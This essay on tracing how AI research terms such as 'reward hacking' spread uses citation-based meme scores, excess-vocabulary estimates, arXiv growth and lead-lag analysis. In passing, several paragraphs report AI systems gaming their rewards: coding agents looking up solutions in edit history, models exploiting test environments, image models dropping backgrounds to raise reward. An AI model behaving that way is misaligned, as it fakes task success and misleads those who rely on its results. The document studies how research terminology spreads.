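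The counts also depend on how papers are assigned to organisations. If a paper belongs only to the organisation that led it, the training programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If any author's affiliation is enough, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The two rules would lead to different conclusions about whether a term has spread beyond the company where it began, because company researchers often join papers that others lead. Funding makes outside adoption even harder to identify, as 120 papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, which may also fund authors with no tie to a safety organisation.

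The makers warn that the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as research on false statements by language models, is fuzzy. They publish the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can draw it elsewhere and see what changes. They also say that the data show how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not the state of the whole field. The data contain no term counts, but the list of 2,328 papers is public, and searching those papers for the three terms would take modest work and give the first usable curve.

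### arXiv's growth and its cap

The denominator has become a problem on arXiv because submissions are growing faster than they used to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly count roughly doubled over eight years and then roughly doubled again in two, partly because AI tools let authors write papers faster.

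Growth was very uneven across subjects. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, writes that computer science submissions sextupled in the last two years. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, says that only the artificial intelligence category grew that much. Avasthi's claim fits the totals better. If all of computer science had grown sixfold and no other subject had shrunk, computer science could have made up at most a fifth of submissions in 2024, when it was already arXiv's largest subject.

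If a fixed share of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category used a term from AI research every year, the term's share of all arXiv papers would still have tripled, because the category grew sixfold while arXiv as a whole grew twofold. Dividing by the number of papers in the category avoids this. However, authors choose their papers' categories and moderators can change them, so the category may not cover the same kind of work in both years.

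According to Gault, arXiv has also seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. A team that splits a study of reward hacking into four papers adds four genuine uses to the term's count, even though only one team has adopted it. This is another reason to count authors as well as papers.

arXiv's countermeasures change the corpus in turn. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. Reviews mention a great many terms in passing, so keeping them out lowers full-text counts for all of those terms at once. In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Since 1 October 2026 each person can submit two papers a month and have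 three under consideration at a time.

Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, and so far it has not reduced the total number of submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a new record. One reason may be that, as Avasthi points out, the cap applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. The cap may still change which papers appear and when. A laboratory with three finished papers and one person to submit them has to hold one back until the next month, and rejected papers also count towards the cap.

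Most such delays won't affect a yearly curve, but a monthly curve that spans October 2026 could show a dip or a bump unrelated to the term. The denominator should be the number of papers arXiv posted in the same category and period, not the number submitted, because moderators reject some submissions and a search can't find those.

### Words that language models prefer

Language models have also changed the wording of papers. If an author asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph about a model that exploits its scoring rule, the chatbot may well supply the phrase "reward hacking". The paper then uses the term correctly, but its author may never have read anything that uses it. Nobody has measured how often this happens with technical terms, but there are good measurements for ordinary words, and the method is useful for any term.

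Kobak and colleagues took the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in a pandemic year with the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. They did the same with words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it in each year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they projected the share for 2024 from the two years before it could have had much effect:

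expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

The formula extends a word's trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024. If the word's share fell between 2021 and 2022, the formula treats the change as zero, so the expected share is never below the 2022 share. This makes the estimate of excess cautious.

They then compared the actual share of abstracts containing each word with the expected share in two ways. The gap, which is the actual share minus the expected one, picks out common words such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The ratio, which is the actual share divided by the expected one, picks out rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected.

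The kind of word mattered more than the number. In 2021, nearly all of the 190 excess words were tied to the subject of the papers, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all of the 454 excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. No medical discovery would make thousands of unrelated authors write "delves" in the same year, so Kobak and colleagues took these words as traces of language models. From the combined gaps of two separate sets of words, they concluded that a model had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts. Even correct shares can mislead when the last year is incomplete. A preprint of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), used data that ended in June 2024 and put the minimum at 10 percent.

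The bound was also low because many model-edited abstracts contain none of the telltale words. Holzwarth and colleagues tightened it. In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33 percent. The excess of 17 points can only have come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so a model must have edited at least 17/67, or 25 percent, of them. Using a well-chosen set of words instead of one raised the estimate for abstracts to 68 percent. For all of 2024 it was 31 percent, more than double the earlier figure.

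These studies cover biomedicine. For computer science, Holzwarth and colleagues cite two estimates, 35 percent and 18 percent, of the share of abstracts in early 2024 that a language model had helped to write. Both estimates used the same abstracts, and the result depended heavily on which models and prompts the researchers used to produce examples of machine writing. Either figure is large enough to matter for a count of terms. But few of the excess words of 2024 were subject words, which suggests that chatbots mostly change an author's verbs and adjectives rather than the technical nouns.

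To apply the projection to a technical term, suppose that 10 in 10,000 papers used the term in 2021 and 12 in 2022. The expected figure for 2024 is 12 + 2 × 2 = 16. If the actual figure is 30, it is 14 more than expected, or about 1.9 times as high, so the term grew faster than its earlier trend.

That result would not show the cause. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as common as expected in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017, in both cases because of an epidemic, not a persuasive paper. Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot separate one cause from another, or even distinguish an author who uses a chatbot from one who has picked up the words it uses often. Use of "reward hacking" could similarly rise because a new kind of model cheats on its tasks.

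A straight line is also the wrong comparison for young terms. Take a term whose share doubles every year, from 1 in 10,000 papers to 2, then 4, then 8. The formula predicts 4 for the last year, so the term appears twice as often as expected. The same would be true in every year the doubling continued, even though the growth rate never changed. The projection also becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the years it is based on. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this about their estimates for 2025, which rest on the trend from 2018 to 2022. People may also by now be copying the models' style or deliberately avoiding it.

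## Following a term along citations

A yearly count can show that more authors are using a term, but not where they got it. If papers that cite a paper using the term are much more likely to use it themselves than papers that don't cite one, the term probably spreads partly through reading, or at least among people who read the same papers.

Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014), in *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, put this idea into a formula. They compare a phrase to a gene that a paper can inherit from the papers it cites, and they call a phrase that replicates in this way a meme. For any term, they divide a collection into papers that cite at least one user of the term and papers that cite none. They then calculate four numbers:

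- The sticking factor is the share of papers citing a user of the term that also use it.
- The sparking factor is the share of papers citing no user that still use it.
- The propagation score is the sticking factor divided by the sparking factor.
- The meme score is the propagation score times the term's frequency, which is the share of all papers that use it.

In an invented collection of 10,000 papers, 400 cite a paper that uses the term, and 100 of those 400 use it themselves, so the sticking factor is 0.25. Of the other 9,600 papers, 24 use it, so the sparking factor is 0.0025. The propagation score is the ratio of the two factors, 100, so a paper that cites a paper using the term is 100 times as likely to use it as one that doesn't. The term appears in 124 papers, or 1.24 percent of the collection, and multiplying that share by the propagation score gives a meme score of 1.24.

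A propagation score of 1 means that papers citing a paper that uses the term are no more likely to use it themselves than other papers are. Words like "of" and "the" score about 1 in the physics papers that Kuhn and colleagues studied. The meme score is meant to pick out a field's important terms automatically. Someone who already has a yearly count of one term will learn more from the propagation score, because the meme score also depends on the term's frequency.

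### Terms with few users

The uncorrected scores are unreliable for rare terms. Suppose only two of the 10,000 papers use some other phrase, the second cites the first, and no other paper cites either. The sticking factor is then 1 (one paper out of one) and the sparking factor is 1/9,999. That single citation gives the phrase a propagation score of 9,999 and a meme score of 2.0, higher than that of the term with 124 users.

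Kuhn and colleagues correct for this by adding a few fictitious papers to the count: δ papers that use every term and cite nothing, and δ papers that use no term and cite everything. The propagation score becomes

[*a* / (*A* + δ)] ÷ [(*b* + δ) / (*B* + δ)]

Here *A* is the number of papers citing a user, and *a* is the number of those that use the term. *B* is the number of papers citing no user, and *b* is the number of those that use the term. With δ = 3, the value they chose, the propagation score of the two-paper phrase drops from 9,999 to about 625, and its meme score drops from 2.0 to 0.125. The propagation score of the term with 124 users drops only from 100 to 88. The rare phrase still has the higher propagation score, so even the corrected score means little for a term with few users.

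The formula also counts self-citations. In the example, the same person may have written both papers. For a study of adoption, it makes sense to first drop every citation between papers that share an author.

### Tests on physics and AI papers

Kuhn and colleagues used 47.1 million publication records from three databases. They concentrated on the titles and abstracts of almost half a million physics papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2009. The three terms with the highest meme scores were "loop quantum cosmology", "unparticle" and "sonoluminescence".

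Two doctoral students with physics degrees judged 450 phrases without knowing which method had picked them. They agreed that 81 percent of the 150 phrases with the highest meme scores were important physics concepts, compared with 25 and 19 percent in two sets of 150 randomly drawn phrases. The meme score is therefore good at finding important concepts, but the students did not judge whether researchers had learned those concepts from the papers they cited.

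In the other main test, Kuhn and colleagues kept the citation network intact and randomly shuffled the texts among its papers. In the stricter version, they shuffled only within runs of 1,000 consecutive papers, so each text stayed close to its real date. The number of terms with a meme score above zero fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356, and the highest scores disappeared. So the shape of the network and the order of publication can't produce high scores by themselves.

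A shared subject can also give a term a high score, however. Authors mostly cite papers on their own subject, and those papers share vocabulary whether or not their authors learned it from each other. Because the shuffle mixes texts from different subjects, it can't rule out this explanation. A stricter test would be to shuffle texts only among papers from the same year and subfield, and measure how much of a term's score remains.

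In the physics data, frequent terms also tend to have lower propagation scores. *Big Missing Data* (2017), which used the score to compare terms inherited from male and female authors, found the same pattern and suggests that rarer terms carry more information. Part of the reason must be arithmetic, because the sticking factor cannot exceed 1. If 10 percent of the papers that cite no user of a term contain it anyway, its propagation score cannot exceed 10. Comparing "reward hacking" with a much rarer term such as "goal misgeneralization" would therefore be biased against "reward hacking", so it is fairer to compare it with terms of about the same frequency.

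*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska et al., 2023) applied the method to the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers. Instead of correcting for small counts, it kept only terms with at least 20 occurrences and a meme score above 0.25. About 80 percent of the 251 remaining terms were meaningful. The rest included "paper" and "results", which passed the threshold because they are so common. A word that appears in a third of all abstracts needs a propagation score of only 1 to reach a meme score of 0.33.

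They added a version of the sticking factor that covers one group of authors at a time. For Big Tech, it is the share of papers that use a term among those citing a Big Tech paper that uses it. When they compared the same terms across groups, terms stuck more often if the cited paper came from Big Tech. When they compared all terms without matching them, purely academic and purely Big Tech papers did not differ. The same calculation could test whether "reward hacking" sticks more often when the cited paper came from the companies where its early promoters worked.

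### When the score falls

In the first invented example, 24 of the 9,600 papers that cite no paper using the term contained it themselves. A variation raises that number to 300 and keeps everything else the same.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing a user | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, papers using the term | 100 | 100 |
| Papers citing no user | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Of these, papers using the term | 24 | 300 |
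| Sticking factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sparking factor | 0.0025 | 0.03125 |
| Propagation score | 100 | 8 |
| Frequency | 1.24% | 4% |
| Meme score | 1.24 | 0.32 |

The term is now more than three times as common, and its propagation score has dropped from 100 to 8. In a real collection, the drop would be less sharp, because some later papers would cite the 276 new users and move into the first group. These numbers don't show that the origin paper lost influence, because at least three different histories can produce them.

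The 276 papers may show that the term has been completely absorbed, becoming so familiar that authors who learned it from the literature no longer cite anyone for it. They may also show no influence at all, if their authors arrived at the term independently through a common cause. Or all 276 may cite a paper that uses it, and the database lacks those references. If the database had them, the first group would contain 676 papers, 376 of them using the term, and the propagation score would be about 216.

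Citation data often has gaps. Of the roughly 419,000 AI papers that Giziński and colleagues could have matched to a second database, 146,525 had no citation information. They were right to remove those papers, because a paper without reference data looks exactly like one that cites no user of the term. Smaller gaps are harder to notice. According to *An increasing citation black hole in ecology and evolution*, an average of 6 percent of references in 2012 appeared only in online supplements, where citation-counting services did not count them. For "specification gaming", the worst gap is probably the missing blog posts. If the collection does not contain the DeepMind post, a paper that took the term from that post and cites it properly is counted as citing no user.

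A search limited to titles and abstracts can also miss papers that use the term. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-hackable" in its title and abstract, but "reward hacking" only in its main text. An exact search for "reward hacking" would therefore miss the paper, even though it presents a dataset of 3,632 reward hacks.

Checking the printed reference lists in a random sample of the 300 papers would show how much of the fall comes from missing data. It is harder to tell whether a paper's writers thought the term too familiar to need a citation or arrived at it independently, since in both cases the paper uses the term without citing anyone for it.

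### Hidden citations

Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when a discovery becomes too familiar to cite. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2024) measures how often this happens by counting hidden citations, which credit a discovery in the text but not in the references.

To find such credits, they needed to know which phrases point to which papers. They started with the 9,999 most cited papers in a large collection of physics texts. For each paper, they gathered the phrases that other authors write just before citing it, up to three per citation. This produced 3.6 million phrase-paper pairs. A topic model, which sorts words that occur together into topics, then assigned each pair to one of 2,000 topics.

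A phrase counts as a catchphrase if at least 95 percent of its occurrences belong to a single topic. For example, "quantum discord" occurred 1,919 times, 1,916 of them in one topic. A cited paper counts as foundational if it accounts for at least 5 percent of a topic's pairs, and the 2001 paper behind quantum discord accounted for about 21 percent. The procedure identified 497 catchphrases and 880 foundational papers in about 350 topics. Two specialists each named the most fundamental paper for ten topics, and the model found 18 of their 20 choices.

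Finally, Meng and colleagues searched 708,484 full texts and counted a hidden citation whenever a paper contained a catchphrase but cited none of the topic's foundational papers. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, so a citation count misses about half the credit. The paper that introduced cosmic inflation in 1981 had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues call these figures for single papers provisional because the method assigns credit to topics, and they then had to divide that credit among papers.

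The data don't show that the most cited discoveries lose the largest share of their credit. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites its foundational work has almost no correlation with the topic's number of citations (0.016). It has a strong negative correlation with the number of papers that mention the topic (−0.611), which suggests that researchers feel less obliged to cite a discovery when it is widely discussed. This chance also falls by about 20 percent over 20 years. Some of the negative correlation may be an artefact, because the number of mentions is also the denominator used to calculate the chance of a citation.

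Hidden citations do not necessarily lower a propagation score, because the score tracks spread from any user of the term. In most of the topics Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60 percent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another work, often a review or an application, that cited the foundational paper. If that other work uses the term, the paper still counts as citing a user. The score can therefore stay high long after people have stopped citing the origin paper.

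The result can also be too low if a method reads only titles and abstracts, because it won't recognize a paper as a user of its own catchphrase when the phrase appears in neither. This was the case for 78.8 percent of the foundational papers, and Meng and colleagues infer that the community usually supplies the name later.

Meng and colleagues also found hidden citations for 206 topics in computer science, including deep reinforcement learning, but their texts end in January 2019, too early for much of the vocabulary of AI safety. More important, the idea of a hidden citation fits some terms better than others. It fits the names of research resources perfectly, because nobody could have independently invented a resource like the UK Biobank, a store of health data and samples. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* reports that 41 percent of the 10,123 articles that mention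 the UK Biobank cite none of the papers that introduced it. But "reward hacking" describes a problem that anyone who trains a model can run into, so a mention without a reference may not be crediting anybody.

### Reading the reward hacking papers

To find out which it is, someone has to read a sample of the papers. The sample should be drawn at random from all the search results, because a search engine's top results favour papers with the term in the title, and it should include a fixed number of papers from each year. For each paper, the reader finds the passage that introduces the term and notes whether it cites the origin paper, a later source, both or neither. The reader then checks the full reference list, since the paper may cite the origin paper for something else. A second reader should code some of the same papers to see whether the two readers agree on the categories.

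Recent papers show all the main patterns. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, cites the 2016 agenda and the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues for its definition of reward hacking, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* does. *Multi-step SWE* also cites two sources from 2025 on cheating by real models.

Other papers cite recent work instead of older sources. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) discusses reward hacking in its related work section, citing benchmarks on which agents have cheated, for instance by looking up solutions in a project's edit history. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) defines the term without a reference, then cites five recent reports of models exploiting their test environments. These papers treat reward hacking as something that happens in current systems, which an older source would not help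 to show.

Papers on image generation can be further removed from the agenda. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of training methods, defines reward hacking without a reference and covers papers that try to prevent it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces the problem as something its authors observed themselves when their image models collapsed into recurring styles and colours, or dropped the background, to raise the reward. They would have seen this whatever they had read, but they must have got the name from somewhere, and the passage doesn't credit anyone for it.

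*PAST* (2026), also on image generation, gives two references for "reward hacking" and a few lines later calls the same problem "reward hijacking". A method that follows exact phrases would miss the link if a later paper copied only "reward hijacking". Kuhn and colleagues noticed that chemical formulas have high propagation scores partly because they have no synonyms. A propagation score for reward hacking should therefore use the whole term family.

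The reader also has to record which term each citation supports, because a database would store only one link between the two papers. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues cites Skalse's paper for "reward gaming" in the introduction and for a formal definition of "reward hacking" in the next section.

*Terminal Wrench* is the least informative case. It lists the agenda and the DeepMind post on specification gaming among its 19 references but cites neither in the text. A citation database records this link to the agenda the same way as the one from *Multi-step SWE*. These few papers can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that papers citing the agenda can relate to it in very different ways.

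### Ritual citations

Some of those references may be ritual citations, which authors add out of custom even though the cited work did not affect their research. The author already knows the term, perhaps from a colleague, and looks for something to cite only after writing the sentence. The propagation score still counts the citation as if the author had learned the term from the cited work.

The effect can be large. In the second invented example, 300 papers use the term without citing a user, and the propagation score is 8. If 200 of those papers also cited the origin paper, 600 papers would cite a user and 300 of them would use the term, giving a sticking factor of 0.5. Of the remaining 9,400 papers, 100 would use it, giving a sparking factor of about 0.0106. The propagation score would rise to 47, even though the research was the same and the term was no more common.

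Comparison with randomized citation graphs does not distinguish ritual citations from those that reflect real influence. Shuffling the texts breaks the link between citation and term in both cases, so both stand out against the shuffled version. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to conventions in how scientists give credit. A difference in propagation score between two terms, or between two decades, may reflect a difference in those conventions.

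Nobody appears to know how many citations of the 2016 agenda are ritual, but such citations are common in other fields. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citing, describes a study of six subjects in the humanities and social sciences that classified 52 percent of citations in history and 44 percent in economics as perfunctory. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports a survey of 198 researchers, 22 of whom said they cite papers taken from another paper's reference list. The pairing of the agenda with Skalse's paper could spread this way, but it is also a sensible choice for anyone who wants one early source and one formal definition.

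One way to look for ritual citations is to imagine removing the reference and see what else in the paper would have to change. Removing the reference to the agenda from *Multi-step SWE* would change very little. The paper describes defences against cheating, such as recompiling the agent's program from its source code and hiding the expected answers. The stated reason is that the grading program has to run code that the agent wrote, which is true regardless of the agenda. The 2025 reports of cheating seem to matter more, since they show that the danger is real. But an author who read the agenda years ago may have learned from it to expect cheating, in which case the citation reflects a real influence that the text does not show.

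Researchers may remember how much a paper they cited influenced their work. In the survey for *Status drives how we cite* (2020), researchers saw a reference from one of their own papers and rated how much it had influenced their research choices. The answers ranged from having motivated the entire project to "paper would've been very similar without this reference". The same question could be sent to everyone who cites the agenda for reward hacking, although people may be reluctant to say that a reference made little difference.

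## Following a term from one community to another

Citations cannot trace a term through every community. Newspapers rarely print references, citation databases omit most forum posts, and an author who picks up a phrase on a forum may not credit anyone for it. Where citations are missing, researchers can compare when each community used the term. If a term was common on an AI alignment forum in 2019 but reached conference papers only in 2022, it may have spread from the forum to the papers. Lead-lag analysis identifies which of two bodies of text takes up a term or topic first and measures the delay before the other does.

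Publication dates need adjusting before anyone compares them, because they mean different things in different communities. A forum post usually appears on the day its author finishes it, while a conference paper usually appears months after submission. AI companies often publish technical reports alongside new models, so those dates depend on when the models launch. News stories follow events, and dozens of outlets may run the same agency story, which should count once. Each document should get the earliest date on which its text existed, such as the submission date of a conference paper or the first version of a preprint. Counting by month or quarter works better than counting by year, since yearly counts can make a two-week gap around New Year look like a year.

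A separate curve for each corpus then shows the share of its documents that use any name in the term family. Comparing first appearances is riskier, because a large corpus tends to come first by chance. Suppose a term is equally common on a preprint server with 50,000 papers a year and in a series of laboratory reports with 2,000 a year, appearing in 1 in 10,000 documents in each. The server will have about five uses in the first year, and the reports about one every five years, so the server would probably appear to lead by years.

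### Sliding one curve along the other

Shi, Nallapati and colleagues (2010), in *Who Leads Whom*, asked whether research grants run ahead of research papers. They had the abstracts of about 471,000 computer science papers and 17,000 grants from the US National Science Foundation, mostly from 1991 to 2008. Citations were no help, because grants don't receive any and the references in a proposal can't cover the research it promises. Their method has four steps:

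1. Fit one topic model to both collections together, so that they share the same 150 topics.
2. For each year, average a topic's share over all the papers, and separately over all the grants.
3. Standardise both curves by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that only their shapes matter.
4. Slide one curve along the other, a year at a time, and keep the shift at which they match best.

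The score for a shift of *τ* years is

*S*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*y* + *τ*) × *g*(*y*)

*p* and *g* are the standardised values for papers and grants, and the sum is over the years *y*. The *τ* with the highest score is the number of years by which papers lag grants.

Papers led on 49 topics, grants led on 67, and the two moved together on 34. In security and cryptography, papers were two years ahead. In neural networks, grants were three years ahead, which Shi and colleagues suggest may show the foundation's confidence in the field. That lead could also arise because a grant comes before the work it pays for.

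Anyone tracing a single term can skip the topic model and compare the term's own curves at different lags. But this method can give the wrong lag for a young term. If a term's share doubles every year on a forum and follows the same path at conferences three years later, the conference share in any given year is exactly an eighth of the forum share. Standardising the curves removes that factor and makes them identical, so the formula returns a lag of zero instead of three years.

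If a term's share of documents doubles every year, a forum that adopted it three years earlier than another community will show the same curve as one that uses it eight times as often, perhaps because the forum discusses little else. The shapes of the curves can reveal a lag only if they contain a peak, a dip or a change of pace. If use of the term has only risen so far, one can compare the dates when each community's share passed a fixed level, such as 1 in 1,000 documents, but a specialised forum will pass any level early.

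Researchers can check the method by first trying it on two sources whose order people already agree on. *LeadLag LDA* (2011) did this with conference papers and journal articles from the Association for Computing Machinery, and recovered the accepted order with a simple comparison of word use before turning to blogs and news media. For alignment terms, preprints and the conference versions of the same papers would make a good test pair.

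### How review creates a false lead

In this invented example, researchers who write conference papers adopt a term half a year before people on a forum do. Reviewing and publishing a paper takes a year.

| Documents using the term (invented) | Early 2020 | Late 2020 | Early 2021 | Late 2021 | Early 2022 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, by date of writing | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
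| Forum posts | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Papers, by date of publication | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Judging by when the texts were written, use of the term peaked in the papers before it peaked on the forum. By date of publication, the forum peaked half a year before the papers, so it seems to have supplied the term. But papers take a year longer than forum posts to be published, so the forum would have seemed to lead by a year even if both groups had taken up the term at the same time.

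Subtracting the delay solves the problem only when the delay is known. Hu, Dong and colleagues, in *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications*, put peer review at three months to a year and a half, depending on the journal and discipline, so a lead of less than about a year over a journal means little. Matching preprints to their published versions would give the actual delays, but the text may have changed between versions, as it did in the Langosco paper.

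Hu and colleagues also show how other differences between two corpora can make one appear to lead the other when it may not. They compared 117,913 astrophysics preprints on arXiv with 166,191 journal articles from 1992 to 2011, and dated each topic's rise to the year when its fitted curve climbed fastest. Journals came first on 34 of the 50 topics, preprints came first on 9, and 7 were ties. This is strange because the team had removed every preprint posted after publication.

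This is probably because they counted papers rather than shares. arXiv only began to take astrophysics preprints in April 1992, and posting spread over the following years, which raised the counts for most topics regardless of astronomers' interests. The journals already had their full readership and authorship. On 13 topics, the journals' fastest growth also fell in the first year the data could show, so its actual timing is unknown.

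### Which ideas travel

Even if one community did use a term first, that shows only that the term was available there before another community took it up. Most new terms never spread widely, and large studies of other sciences give some idea of how the ones that do are different.

Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, treated each new term as a new idea. A program picked out coherent phrases from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles published between 1900 and 2016. Cleaning left 624,934 phrases. Nearly every phrase looks new in the early years of any corpus, and the yearly number of new phrases settled into steady growth only around 1992. The team therefore kept the 56,540 phrases that first appeared from 1993 onwards, and counted how many articles used each one in each later year.

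Most of the phrases stayed rare, while "smartphone" and "gene ontology" reached 900 to 1,450 articles a year. Some of the successful phrases had no inventor in any useful sense. "Hurricane Katrina" is on the list for 2005, and its spread through the social sciences clearly had a common cause, the hurricane itself.

For each phrase and year, the team measured who used the phrase and which other terms appeared alongside it, then tested whether these predicted the number of articles using it the following year. Ideas spread more widely when they reached many authors who had not worked together, and when people used them consistently from year to year, alongside prominent concepts and within an existing line of research. These conditions mattered more later, as an idea spread, than at the start.

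The measure of whether authors had worked together would be easy to apply to "specification gaming". Among everyone who used the term in a given year, it is the share of possible pairs who had written together in the previous ten years. Ten people from one laboratory who have all written with one another score 45/45, or 1. Forty people in ten separate teams of four score 60/780, or about 0.08. A low score suggests that a term has spread beyond the community where it began.

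But the score also falls almost automatically as a term gains users, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Some of the link that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore exist because popularity leads to scattered authors, rather than the reverse. Separating the two effects would take a study designed to estimate causal effects in a network.

Terms do not always start at the most prestigious institutions and spread to the rest. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Vogue in American Sociology (2011-2020)*, using 4,747 dissertations from 114 US departments. They found that fashionable terms circulated mainly among the core institutions, while others developed their own specialities. Similarly, an AI term could be common in the papers of a few large laboratories and rare elsewhere.

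Concepts cross from research into practice even more rarely. Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?*, followed about 450,000 concepts that first appeared in papers between 1995 and 2014. They counted a concept as transferred once it had been used at least five times in patents or clinical trials. About 2.7 percent reached patents. About 11.3 percent of the concepts from biology and health, the fields where a trial makes sense, reached clinical trials.

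The concepts that reached patents had gained authors faster, and their earlier users kept using them. They appeared more often in engineering and in venues that mix disciplines, and more of their authors worked in industry. They also tended to appear next to concepts that had already reached patents. "Search engine", for example, appeared in papers in 1992 and in patents in 1998, and the share of its neighbouring concepts already in patents rose quickly just before 1998. A similar study in AI could follow terms from papers into company reports, with a minimum number of uses to exclude passing mentions.

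### Technical language and distance

A term can gain thousands of users without leaving its own field. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, measured how far biomedical concepts spread. For each concept introduced between 1980 and 2009, they compared the papers that used it within a year of its first appearance with all those that did so within ten years. An embedding model turned each abstract into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar abstracts getting similar lists. They defined the breadth of a concept's adoption as the median distance between the early papers and the ten-year group.

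Their example measures distance from a famous 1996 paper on immunity in fruit flies. Another paper on the same narrow subject is at 0.33, one on immunity in mammals at 0.58, and one from an unrelated part of biomedicine at 0.74. Between 1980 and 2009, the breadth of adoption fell by about 0.06, or half a standard deviation.

Over the same period, the share of common words in the abstracts that introduced new concepts fell by about 4 percentage points. Berkes and Gaetani report that concepts introduced in plainer language spread more broadly, even after accounting for features of the idea itself. They explain this with a trade-off: plain language helps distant readers understand an idea, but it loses the precision that nearby colleagues need. As ideas build on more earlier work, that loss matters more, and scientists choose to write for nearby colleagues.

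The embeddings may respond to style as well as content. When a language model rewrote the fruit fly abstract in plain words, the new version was 0.20 away from the original, more than three times the whole decline. To check whether a general change in how scientists write caused the decline, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas. The distance for these papers rose slightly, so such a change can't explain why the real adopters came closer.

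By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that the concepts that reached patents appeared in harder language than those that did not. Both results may be right, because they concern different readers. A patent lawyer or an engineer may need an exact description, while a researcher in a distant field first needs to see why the idea is relevant. The studies also measured difficulty differently, one with a standard readability formula and the other by counting common words.

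A researcher who works on image generation can guess what "reward hacking" means because it consists of two everyday words, while "goal misgeneralization" needs an explanation. If plain names help as plain abstracts seem to, "reward hacking" should spread further, and its appearance in papers on image generation fits that. But people can also use a term this easy to understand without having read its source.

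### The gap between safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring communities in machine learning with different vocabularies. Safety researchers mostly ask how to keep capable systems under control, and ethics researchers study harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much the two groups work together.

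The researchers searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The researchers therefore used a language model to screen the 11,831 matching papers, and kept 6,442. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on all their papers together.

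The headline result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community. The figure is 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. These three numbers are consistent only if the calculation leaves out mixed authors. Out of every 1,000 collaborations, 469 would join two safety authors, 362 two ethics authors, and 169 one of each, leaving none that involve mixed authors. Yet mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network (2,328 of 4,564). The separation among the remaining authors is real, since random pairing would put only about 51 percent of their collaborations within a community, but these authors are the less connected half of the field.

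Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide.

A term that crosses such a gap would be better evidence of adoption than one that spreads among people who already write together. The first papers to use the term in the new community deserve a close reading, especially their author lists. If "reward hacking" enters ethics papers through someone who also publishes on safety, that person brought the term with them. If it appears in papers by people with no such ties, they must have met it some other way, perhaps by reading. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship cannot show what people have read.

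Their data cannot show whether ethics researchers have adopted "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", because both terms are on the list of safety keywords. A fairness paper with four ethics keywords and no safety keywords counts as pure ethics. If its abstract also mentioned reward hacking, one of its five keywords would be a safety keyword, and the paper would count as mixed. By definition, then, no pure ethics paper uses either term, however many ethics researchers adopt it.

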